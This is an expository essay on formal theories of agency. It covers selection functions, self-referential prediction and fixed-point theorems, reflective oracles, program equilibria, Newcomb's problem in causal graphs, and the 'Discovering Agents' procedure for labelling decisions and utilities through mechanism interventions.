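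An observer can learn only a limited amount about an agent from one action. Someone who sees only that an investor staked 1 can't tell which payout the investor had in mind. A ranking of many options provides more information than one choice. Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that if a decision maker's ranking of interventions satisfies certain axioms, one can construct from it a causal model, a probability for what she is uncertain about, and a utility over outcomes. An observer therefore needs her preferences over a wide range of interventions, most of which nobody will ever carry out, but doesn't need direct access to her model.

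### Selection functions

The type already had a mathematical theory when Garrabrant wrote his post. In *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, Escardó and Oliva call a function of type (X → R) → X a selection function, where R can be any set of outcomes. Their example is a driver choosing where to buy petrol. The input assigns a price to each station, and the selection function picks the cheapest station. If prices change, the driver may go to a different station, but her selection function stays the same. Likewise, the investor uses the same rule for turning models into stakes when the model changes.

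Selection functions have a counterpart called quantifiers, which have type (X → R) → R and return the desired outcome instead of the choice. For the driver, the quantifier returns the lowest price and the selection function returns a station that charges it. Every selection function determines a quantifier, which returns the outcome of the selected choice. The reverse fails when no choice leads to the desired outcome. For example, if the quantifier always returns 0 and every choice leads to 1, no selection function can pick a choice whose outcome is 0.

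The theory becomes more useful when there are several choices in a row. Suppose that the driver picks the station but the owner, who owns both stations and wants the highest price, picks the fuel. With made-up prices:

| | Regular | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Station 1 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Station 2 | 1.70 | 1.90 |

Escardó and Oliva work backwards from the owner's choice. At each station the owner would sell premium, so the driver would pay 2.10 at Station 1 or 1.90 at Station 2, and she goes to Station 2. If she could also choose the fuel, she would buy regular at Station 1 for 1.50. Escardó and Oliva define a product that combines the driver's selection function with the owner's into a single selection function for the pair of choices. The product extends to any finite number of rounds.

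The driver's model of the consequences of her choice therefore includes the owner's selection function. Influence diagrams require a modeller to solve for each decision rule from outside the diagram, but here the calculation is a function that the modeller can write down. Its inputs are the selection functions and the outcome of every sequence of moves.

*Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) explains when the product of selection functions agrees with standard game theory. If each player's selection function always picks one of their best options, the product gives the play of a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game. If the selection functions instead return all the best options when there are ties, the product does not in general give these equilibria. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types*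 (2022) extends the theory to games where earlier moves determine which moves are available later. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player can't use a square that is already full. The players' selection functions in that game alternate between argmin and argmax.

Selection functions don't have to maximise anything. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extends Nash's existence theorem to simultaneous games in which arbitrary selection functions replace argmax. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) gives an alternative called fix, which takes a function from a set to itself and returns the function's fixed points.

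A forecaster who wants her published forecast to come true would use fix. Suppose she predicts election turnout, and publishing a forecast of x per cent makes turnout 50 + 0.2x per cent. She should publish 62.5, since turnout will then be 62.5. Like the investor's choice, hers depends on a model of its own consequences, but she is not trying to make turnout high or low.

### Functions of the right type that are not agents

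Having the type (A → B) → A isn't enough to make something an agent, because a function that returns the same action for every model also has this type. Examples are an investor who always stakes 1, whatever anyone tells her about the payout, and a rock whose only "action" is to stay where it is.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post shows that the constant functions are, in a sense, the minimum. No general recipe produces a function of this type for all sets A and B, since A might be empty. Writing one therefore requires knowing something about one of the sets. Knowing one element of A is enough, but it only allows the function that always returns that element.

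In Wentworth's causal version, a variable defined by a constant function is an ordinary variable. Its equation may mention M, but editing other lines of M never changes its value. One could therefore require a model-reading variable to respond to changes in the model, which would exclude the rock and keep the investor.

It also keeps Count, the variable that counts the arrows in M, and anything that runs on it. Someone could wire a machine to stake 1 if Count is even and 0 if it is odd. The machine reads its model and its stake affects the payout, but it doesn't stake money to bring about any outcome. The type doesn't specify what the agent wants. With argmax, the goal is in the numbers that the function assigns to each action. When B is a set of plain outcomes, such as "wet" and "dry", any preference between them is implicit in the function that picks the action, and anyone who wants the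 account to identify goals still has to extract it.

### Can a utility explain every model-reading variable?

A reader pointed Wentworth to an earlier formalism with explicit utility and maximisation nodes. His own notation has neither, though it can represent a maximiser, such as the investor. He didn't know whether every variable that takes a model as input maximises some utility over the variables in that model, however artificial the utility. If not, he noted, there is a clear qualitative difference between goal-directed and arbitrary behaviour in these systems.

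Whether a function is a maximiser depends on what counts as a utility. If ties count, every function of the right type maximises a utility that is the same for every outcome. If the utility can depend on the model as well as on the variables in it, every such function maximises a utility that assigns 1 to whatever the function does and 0 to everything else. In both cases, calling a function a maximiser doesn't distinguish it from any other function of that type.

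Suppose instead that the utility u(a, b) depends only on the action and the outcome, and that the chosen action must be strictly better than the alternative. The four models with two actions and two outcomes are enough for a counterexample. Consider a variable that takes action 1 when its choice makes no difference to the outcome, and action 0 when it does. Its choices require that:

- under "always 0", u(1, 0) > u(0, 0)
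- under "same", u(0, 0) > u(1, 1)
- under "always 1", u(1, 1) > u(0, 1)
- under "opposite", u(0, 1) > u(1, 0)

Together, these conditions would require u(1, 0) to be greater than itself, which is impossible. So no utility function of this kind explains the variable, and the answer to Wentworth's question is no for deterministic models this simple.

Sixteen rules assign one of two actions to each of the four models, and fourteen of them are consistent with maximising some utility. The exceptions are the rule followed by the variable just described and its mirror image. The restriction gets tighter as the number of outcomes grows. With two actions and three outcomes, 230 of the 512 possible rules are consistent with maximising a utility, and with four outcomes 6,902 of 65,536 are, or about one in ten. Maximising a utility is therefore a real constraint on how a variable responds to its model,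 if an observer can see the responses to many models.

A utility can still explain the constant functions, because u can reward one action. This is the familiar complaint that a rock maximises the utility of staying put. Requiring the utility to depend only on outcomes, and to differ between at least two of them, could exclude the rock. A rule that always picks action 1 then fails, because it gets outcome 1 under "same" and outcome 0 under "opposite", although both outcomes are available in both cases.

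But this stricter requirement would also exclude the forecaster. If publishing x made the turnout 70 − 0.2x instead of 50 + 0.2x, she would publish about 58.3 instead of 62.5, and the turnout would match her forecast in both cases. She could have produced any turnout between 50 and 70 per cent in either case, so no preference over turnout alone explains why she produced different ones. A utility that penalises the gap between forecast and turnout explains it, but that utility depends on her action. So a rule strict enough to exclude the rock excludes at least one case that looks like an agent, and the line Wentworth hopes to draw between goal-directed and arbitrary behaviour depends partly on which variables the modeller lets the utility cover.

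### Later uses

The forum lists posts from September 2018 to March 2026 that link to Garrabrant's, including work on bargaining, game theory and the origin of causal variables. Some are attempts to fill in what his formula leaves out, though a link doesn't necessarily mean that a post builds on the formula.

A post from December 2022 argues that one selection function is not enough. It splits an agent into an epistemic part, which chooses a probabilistic forecast of each action's outcome, and an instrumental part, which chooses an action given that forecast. At each step the agent picks a forecast, acts on it, observes what happens, and uses the forecast's score to improve the next one. The investor can therefore discover a fixed payout that nobody told her about, because she loses money and revises her model. The author also tried treating A → B as the real relationship between actions and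 outcomes, without any beliefs, but marked the attempt as a failure.

The March 2026 post on separating prediction from goal-seeking describes how mixing the two leads some people to avoid imagining futures they don't want, which makes their predictions and decisions worse. The author recommends simulating the future with as little bias as possible and applying preferences only to the choice at hand. The author acknowledges that the evidence is mostly their observation of themselves and others.

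The investor example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the payout is equally likely to be 1.5A or 0.2A. The average is 0.85A, so she should stake nothing. If she can't bear to think about the bad case, her model contains only 1.5A, so she stakes 1 and loses 0.15 on average. Her rule for choosing a stake is the same as before and still gives the best action according to her model, but her preferences have made the model wrong. The model is an input to Garrabrant's formula, so the formula allows both this case and that of an investor with accurate beliefs.

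Mathematicians have continued to develop selection functions separately. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2025), a talk on the subject, includes selection functions whose output has more structure than a single choice. The output could be a set of acceptable actions, for instance, which would suit agents that are indifferent between several options, but this doesn't help decide which selection functions belong to agents.

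## Handling agents that model themselves and each other

The investor didn't have to predict her own action, because do(A = a, M) removed her equation before she compared stakes. Other agents do need to predict their own actions. Before starting a diet, a person has to judge whether she will keep to it, and a chess player who anticipates her opponent has to consider what the opponent expects her to do.

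### A variable that contradicts its own prediction

The smallest case that goes wrong has one variable, A, which is either 0 or 1:

- A := 1 − (the value that M predicts for A)

M contains a line that sets A to 1 if M predicts 0 and to 0 if M predicts 1, so M's prediction of A is wrong either way. A behaves like a party guest who hears her host's prediction and always does the opposite. The host can still predict her correctly if he keeps the prediction to himself.

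In Clunc, this line would run forever, because calculating A requires a copy of the model, where calculating A requires another copy, and so on. The factorial model stopped because n was smaller in each copy, but here every copy is the same.

Predicting a probability can help. Suppose M assigns probability p to A being 1, and A is then 1 with probability 1 − p. The prediction is correct if p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2. In the host and guest example, the host predicts an even chance that the guest will come, and the guest decides by tossing a coin.

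This works only because the guest's response to the prediction is gradual. Suppose instead that she comes if the host's predicted probability p of her coming is at most 1/2, and stays at home otherwise. If p is at most 1/2, she is certain to come, so p should have been 1. If p is above 1/2, she is certain to stay at home, so p should have been 0. No prediction is correct unless she can instead toss a fair coin when p is exactly 1/2.

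Different theorems cover these cases:

| What the variable reads and returns | Is there a consistent prediction? | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 0 or 1, returns 0 or 1 | Not always, since swapping 0 and 1 leaves neither fixed | Lawvere |
| Reads a probability, returns one that changes continuously with it | Always at least one | Brouwer |
| Reads a probability and jumps, but can return any mixture at the jump | Always at least one | Kakutani |
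| Reads its own source code | The program exists, but it may never finish running | Kleene |

Brouwer's theorem holds for a single probability because the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Kakutani's theorem extends this to functions that return a set of values, if the sets have no gaps and meet some technical conditions. The first case has no general solution because, by Lawvere's theorem, no table of yes-or-no predictions can be right about every variable that can depend on the table.

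### Matching pennies

Garrabrant's *(A → B) → A* extends the problem to two players whose utilities each depend on both actions. Fixing the second player's action gives the first player a model of how her own action affects her utility, which she uses to pick an action. The same is true in reverse, so each player's action determines the other's, which makes a cycle. Garrabrant argues that the cycle makes sense only if the arrows from models to actions lose enough information to avoid a contradiction.

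In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. If the first player chooses heads, the second's best reply is tails, and the first player's best reply to tails is tails. If the first player starts with tails, the same two steps lead back to heads, so together they act like the earlier function that swaps 0 and 1. Each player finds the best reply by argmax, which loses information, so losing some information isn't enough to prevent the contradiction.

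Game theorists solve this by letting the players randomise. Suppose the first player chooses heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The first player wins with probability q if she chooses heads and 1 − q if she chooses tails. If q is 0.6, she should always choose heads. But then the second player should always choose tails, so q would be 0, not 0.6. The only consistent pair is p = q = 1/2, where each player wins half the time.

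At that point both actions are equally good for both players. Tossing a fair coin is a best reply, but so is choosing heads every time, so the equation "do whatever is best according to M" doesn't determine that a player will toss the coin.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) objects to game theory's need for a list of players, since players are physical things and no more special than rocks or clouds. It therefore represents the world as one large program and the players as smaller programs inside it. The players can't predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Instead they consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program returns 1 greater than p?" If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may flip a coin to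 choose its answer.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules allow a random answer at that probability.

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle a single question. In one of Fallenstein and colleagues' examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Suppose these are worth 1 and 0.75 to the agent. A helper program returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly 0.5 and the oracle could randomise its answer. When several such agents play a game, their action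 probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers all their questions correctly.

The players are now ordinary parts of the world program, which largely removes the agent label. But the modeller still writes the maximisation into each player's code and supplies a separate program for what would happen under each action.

No ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove that a program can approximate it as closely as one likes, but can't determine how close it has come. They use this result to solve an old problem about players who learn. Players can learn to predict each other if each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use, but a player's best strategy may lie outside the set that the others consider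 possible. They construct a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players with reasonable beliefs over the set. They also build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also treats the agent as part of what the agent predicts. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes a part that generates the agent's own actions. An agent derives two models from these beliefs: a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts what it will observe afterwards.

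### When several predictions are consistent

A guest who always does what her host predicts causes the opposite problem. He is right whether he predicts that she will come or that she won't, and every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent.

The same thing happens when two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, North or South. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. This game has three Nash equilibria: both go to North, both go to South, or each tosses a fair coin to choose.

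In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2014), Joseph Halpern allows causal models whose equations have several solutions or none. He counts a causal claim as true if it holds in every solution. If the equations say that each friend goes wherever the other goes, it is true that they go to the same café, but it isn't true that they go to North. If a model has no solutions, every such claim counts as true, including both the claim that the contrary guest comes and the claim that the guest stays at home.

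Having several solutions makes it harder to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose North improves and meeting there becomes worth 2 to each friend. They can still both go to North or both go to South. In the third equilibrium, each now goes to North with probability 1/3, since 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3. If they had been tossing coins, the improvement would make them less likely to go to the better café. M determines which outcomes are possible but not which one occurs, so a modeller who wants a prediction has to add information, such as the friends' habits. This ambiguity is a problem for any account that identifies agents by how they respond to changes.

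The modeller's choice of reflective oracle determines which Nash equilibrium the players reach. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads the players to it. Two modellers could therefore agree on the whole world program and still make different predictions if they chose different oracles.

Settable systems, a formalism that Hammond and colleagues compare with their causal games, handle cycles by splitting a variable in two. The "setting" is the value other equations use, and the "response" is the value the variable's own equation returns. For the guest, the host's prediction of her behaviour would be the setting, and her actual behaviour would be the response. The modeller can then represent a mismatch between the two without contradiction.

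### A finite model that contains itself

Wentworth raises a different difficulty in a forum discussion. A person is part of the world, so any complete world model in her head must include her and therefore itself. Another reader asked why she couldn't treat herself as a black box. Wentworth replied that the person would still need a model of what the box does, and that she should be able to learn something from a scan of her own brain.

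A model that contains itself sounds as if it has to be infinitely large, but it doesn't. Consider this instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it prints the instruction itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. Kleene's recursion theorem gives the general result, and Fallenstein and colleagues point out that it also allows two programs to have each other's source code.

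Wentworth proposes writing a causal model in the same way and expanding the inner copies only as needed, as Clunc does. The remaining problem is which questions such a model can answer. A quine makes a self-containing model finite, but it doesn't guarantee that the equations have a consistent solution. The contrary guest's question about her own behaviour still has no answer, however she stores the model.

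### Programs that prove things about each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes Tennenholtz's (2004) program equilibrium as a situation where neither side can improve its expected payoff by replacing its program.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. If X is provable, each copy will find a proof and cooperate, so X is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X, so both copies cooperate. Neither player gains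 by submitting a program that always defects, because FairBot would then defect too.

A contrary program defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose it plays against its own copy. If it could prove that the copy cooperates, the copy would find the same proof and defect. Assuming that the programs can prove only true statements, there is no such proof, so both cooperate, though neither can prove that the other does. The oracle would toss a coin here, whereas the proof search finds nothing and the program falls back on its default action.

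The problem of several solutions also arises with proof searches. If two copies of a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects play each other, both defect, by the same argument from Löb's theorem. This happens even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-fulfilling, and the outcome is whichever one the programs try to prove.

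A January 2024 forum post on open-source games concludes that a program that plays them can't keep its goals and beliefs in separate parts, because someone has to specify which self-fulfilling prophecy it should look for. The advice to predict first and apply preferences afterwards therefore works only when the facts determine which prediction is right.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, t Napel and Müller) replaces programs with lists of numerical parameters. Each player's probability of taking each action can depend on every player's parameters, and the paper proves some basic results about when equilibria exist.

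### Newcomb's problem

Another remedy is to restrict what a variable can depend on. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) does this for problems where somebody predicts an agent's choice. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that the agent would take only that box.

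Their graph includes the agent's decision rule as a variable alongside the decision itself. The rule influences the decision and, through the predictor's method, the prediction. The decision and the prediction then determine the payoff. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should choose here, and the graph turns their disagreement into a choice between three calculations:

- Evidential decision theory conditions on the decision. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent takes one box.
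- Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision. The chance of the million is then the same for both options, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. The agent takes both.
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule, which changes the prediction as well as the decision. The values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent takes one box.

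Unlike in an influence diagram, the decision has a probability distribution from the start. The graph still has a designated decision and utility, and the modeller does the maximising outside the graph.

The contrary guest reappears when both boxes are transparent. The agent now sees whether the million is there before she chooses, so the prediction influences her decision. If the prediction also depends on the decision, the graph has a cycle. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli avoid this by making the prediction depend on the decision rule. Their predictor fills the box if he predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The difference is easiest to see with a perfect predictor and the four possible rules:

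| Agent's rule | Predictor reads the decision | Predictor reads the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Full, agent gets $1,000,000 | Full, agent gets $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Empty, agent gets $1,000 | Empty, agent gets $1,000 |
| Take one only if it is full | Full or empty, both consistent | Full, agent gets $1,000,000 |
| Take one only if it is empty | No consistent outcome | Empty, agent gets $0 |

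In the last column, every rule has exactly one outcome. The restriction works because the predictor asks what the agent would do in a specified situation, and the agent's rule determines this in advance. The restriction doesn't help the host whose guest insists on hearing what she will actually do.

This graph is not enough for functional decision theory when an agent faces a copy of itself. Suppose two programs with the same source code play a prisoner's dilemma. An intervention on one program's rule could change only how that copy runs, or it could change what the code does wherever it runs. Functional decision theory recommends cooperation only under the second kind of intervention, because that kind also changes what the opponent does. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli accept that nobody yet knows how to discover the effects of such an intervention by experiment.

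### Agents whose models are wrong

All these remedies assume that agents read the true model, or at least agree about the game. The investor whose broker secretly fixed the payout at 0.8 did neither, and Wentworth would count her case as a failure of the description. The failure is limited, because the description still gives the right answer for every change she hears about. But she is still acting for the sake of a gain even though she was deceived, and a theory of agents should be able to represent her mistake.

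*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer 2014, first published in 2008) represents mistakes by giving each mental model its own influence diagram. A special node specifies which diagram an agent uses for a decision, or which one somebody else believes she uses. For the deceived investor, the payout is 0.8 in the main diagram and 1.5A in a second diagram, and the special node specifies that she uses the second to decide. Gal and Pfeffer distinguish the best response from the strategy actually played. In the main diagram, the investor's best response is to stake 0, but she actually stakes 1.

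The diagrams can also refer to each other. Gal and Pfeffer's most successful example is rock-paper-scissors, where Bob has a program that predicts Alice's next move from her past ones. Suppose it predicts rock. If Alice follows her pattern, Bob should play paper. If she expects paper, she will play scissors, and Bob should play rock. If she expects rock, she will play paper. Bob doesn't know how far ahead she is thinking, so he gives each possibility a probability. With made-up probabilities of 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for scissors and 0.2 for paper, playing paper wins 0.5 of the time and loses 0.3, which is better than his other options. He revises the probabilities as the match goes on.

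Gal and Pfeffer tested a player built this way against the ten top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, and it beat them all in matches of 3,000 rounds. However, they let these opponents use only the last 100 rounds of play, and they stopped the competition winner from returning to random play when it was losing. Their own player used only the last four rounds. The result supports their claim that modelling an opponent's reasoning can help a player, but it doesn't show that their player would have won the original competition.

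Networks of influence diagrams also restrict what an agent can read. Bob's diagram can refer to Alice's while hers refers back to his, but Gal and Pfeffer forbid cycles in which the same agent models itself at every step. They prove that every network that meets this restriction can be converted into a single influence diagram without cycles. When Alice and Bob model each other, their strategies still depend on each other, so the modeller has to find a Nash equilibrium.

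*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) represents the same kind of disagreement with a tree of subjective models, where each model represents the beliefs of an agent in the model above it. In its example, an AI agent is wrong both about the game it is playing and about what a human believes.

These formalisms can represent the broker's secret, but every mental model in them is made of diagrams with decision and utility nodes. Modellers therefore still have to know that the investor's stake is a decision, and what she wants from it, before they can represent her mistake.

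## Finding decisions by intervening on mechanisms

A modeller could test whether the investor's stake is a decision by changing the payout, making sure the investor hears about it, and seeing whether the stake changes. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a full procedure. It takes a set of variables and the results of experiments on them, and produces an influence diagram that labels the decisions, the utilities and the agents they belong to.

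### The definition

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that prices its product to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

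This is close to Wentworth's remark that agents differ from other variables only in their off-equilibrium behaviour. Relying on that behaviour makes the definition harder to apply than one based on what a system actually does, since somebody has to change the system's surroundings. But definitions based on actual behaviour have problems too. One such definition counts a system as an agent if its behaviour has a much shorter description once we know its objective. Kenton and colleagues point out that the rock might pass this test, because its size is exactly right for blocking the pipe. Very simple agents might fail it, because if a system only ever goes left or right, "right" is already about as short as a description of its behaviour can be.

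Another definition is based on parts of the universe that move predictably towards a small set of target states. Kenton and colleagues object that it does not specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment. A modeller needs this distinction to label the nodes of a graph.

### One mechanism for each variable

Wentworth's M is a single object, and the investor's stake takes all of it as input. Kenton and colleagues instead split the model into one piece per variable and treat each piece as a variable too. They call the original variables object-level variables and the new ones mechanism variables. The mechanism variable for an object-level variable V, written M(V) here, determines how V depends on its object-level parents. For example, M(Gauge) includes the gauge's error rate of one in ten. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule.

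The enlarged graph has three kinds of edge. Object-level edges join the original variables, as before. A functional edge runs from each mechanism variable to the variable it controls. A mechanism edge from M(W) to M(V) means that changing how W works changes how V works, even when every other mechanism stays the same.

Most causal models have no mechanism edges, because modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the distribution of altitudes differs between countries, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature stays the same. The pilot's rule for launching, by contrast, depends on how reliable the gauge is.

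The strange loop is now visible in the graph. An object-level edge runs from the investor's stake A to the payout B, and a mechanism edge runs the other way, from M(B) to M(A). The graph still has no cycle. Kenton and colleagues connect this backwards mechanism edge with Garrabrant's later description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past through a model of the future.

Splitting M also solves the problem with the dishonest broker. Fixing the payout in secret is an intervention on B, which does not change M(A). This corresponds to intervening after the agents settle on their rules. Announcing the change makes it an intervention on M(B), to which M(A) can respond, and this corresponds to intervening before the agents settle on their rules.

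The contrary guest can't arise from a single variable in this framework, because no variable may have an arrow to itself. But mechanism edges can form cycles. When two players each choose a rule that depends on the other's, M(first player) and M(second player) point at each other. Kenton and colleagues assume that the equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. This assumption excludes games with several equilibria, such as the one with the two cafés.

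### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

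If the mouse chooses right, it can move right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance of getting the cheese is 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 30%, so it chooses right.

In this model p belongs to M(X), because it fixes how the mouse's position depends on its choice. Likewise q belongs to M(U), because it fixes how getting the cheese depends on the mouse's position. The location of the cheese is not a separate variable. The table shows what happens under different mechanisms, assuming that the mouse knows about them:

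| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | either |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | either |

Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 in the first row. Moving the cheese changes the choice from right to left, so there is a mechanism edge from M(U) to M(D). Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way also changes the choice, so there is a mechanism edge from M(X) to M(D) too. Moving the cheese only part of the way, from 0.9 to 0.6, does not change the choice, just as the investor staked 1 under both 1.5A and 1.2A.

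If somebody instead picks up the mouse after it has chosen and puts it in the left square, they intervene on X itself. The choice has already happened, so there is no arrow from X to D.

### Telling a goal from a means

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese, and its position matters to it as a way of getting there. To separate the goal from the means, Kenton and colleagues use a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. Setting p to 0.5 does this to the mouse's position, which then no longer depends on the mouse's choice. Setting q to 0.5 does it to the cheese. The mouse knows about both interventions because they change mechanisms.

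A mechanism edge from M(W) to M(V) is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. M(V) still responds to M(W) after somebody makes all the children of W ignore W.
2. M(V) stops responding to M(W) after somebody makes all the children of V ignore V.

The first test shows whether W matters in itself or only because it affects something downstream. The second shows whether M(V) responds to M(W) because of V's own effects.

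The edge from the position's mechanism, M(X), fails the first test. X has one child, U, and setting q to 0.5 makes U independent of X. The mouse then has an even chance of getting the cheese wherever it ends up, so changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 gives it no reason to change its choice.

The edge from M(U) passes the first test because U has no children. For the second test, we set p to 0.5, which makes the position independent of the choice. Moving the cheese from right to left then gives the mouse no reason to change its choice, so the edge passes this test too and is terminal. As expected, D is therefore labelled a decision, U a utility, and X an ordinary chance variable.

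### From experiments to a labelled diagram

Algorithm 1 carries out these tests for any set of variables, starting by finding the arrows. To check for an arrow from W to V, an experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes W, and sees whether the distribution of V changes. There is an arrow if it changes for at least one setting of the other variables. The mouse model has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables, which gives thirty ordered pairs to check. Seven of them have arrows: two object-level edges, three functional edges and two mechanism edges.

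The algorithm then checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. If the graph passes, the algorithm applies the two tests to each mechanism edge and marks the terminal ones. It takes the division into object-level and mechanism variables as given.

Algorithm 2 turns the result into an influence diagram. It labels a variable V a decision if its mechanism M(V) has an incoming terminal edge, a utility if M(V) has an outgoing terminal edge, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. The algorithm then discards the mechanisms and keeps the labelled object-level graph.

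Before it can rule out an arrow, Algorithm 1 as written has to try every combination of settings for the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. In a comment under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, one of them estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this is right only for the number of pairs. The paper mentions that faster methods exist but usually require further assumptions.

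### When the labels are right

Kenton and colleagues give two sets of conditions. The weaker set is meant to ensure that the procedure finds a decision that is really there:

- The model includes something the agent cares about, or a step on the way to it from the decision.
- The agent cares about it enough for its mechanism to affect what the agent does.
- The experimenter can make changes that alter which policy is best.
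- The agent's policy can respond to those changes.

If an experimenter could only vary q between 0.6 and 0.9 and couldn't alter the ice, she would fail the third condition and conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that D is identified as a decision. Suppose a mouse always heads for the side where the cheese is more likely, even when p is 0.5 and its choice makes no difference. It meets the conditions, but its choice still responds to M(U) even when its position no longer depends on D, so the edge from M(U) fails the second test and D is classified as a chance variable. A real mouse might well behave this way out of habit.

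Even when the procedure finds every decision, it can also label other variables as decisions. One example is the variable described earlier, which takes action 1 when its action makes no difference to the outcome and action 0 when it does. Changing the outcome's mechanism from "always 0" to "same" changes the variable's action, and the outcome has no children, so the edge passes the first test. When the outcome does not depend on the action, the only mechanisms left are "always 0" and "always 1". The variable takes action 1 under both, so the edge also passes the second test. Algorithm 2 would therefore label this variable a decision and the outcome its utility, although no utility over actions and outcomes explains the variable's behavior.

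To exclude false positives, Kenton and colleagues make five stronger assumptions about the system:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, which form a connected group along the paths from its decisions to its utilities, and no such path joins the groups of different agents.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent maximises expected utility in every situation it could face, given the rules of the others.
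3. An agent with several equally good rules always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way she likes.

Theorem 1 proves that if a system meets these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns the correct influence diagram. To show that the procedure finds every decision, the proof takes a path from the decision to one of the agent's utilities. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1. The agent then picks 1. When she reverses the last step, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the edge. If she cuts the decision off from its effects, every rule is equally good, and the third assumption keeps the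 agent from switching for no reason, so the edge is terminal. For the mouse, this means setting p and q to 1 and then changing q to 0.

The proof excludes false decisions much more quickly, because the fourth assumption rules them out directly. The proof starts from a system whose true decisions and utilities are already fixed, which matters for whether the theorem presupposes agents.

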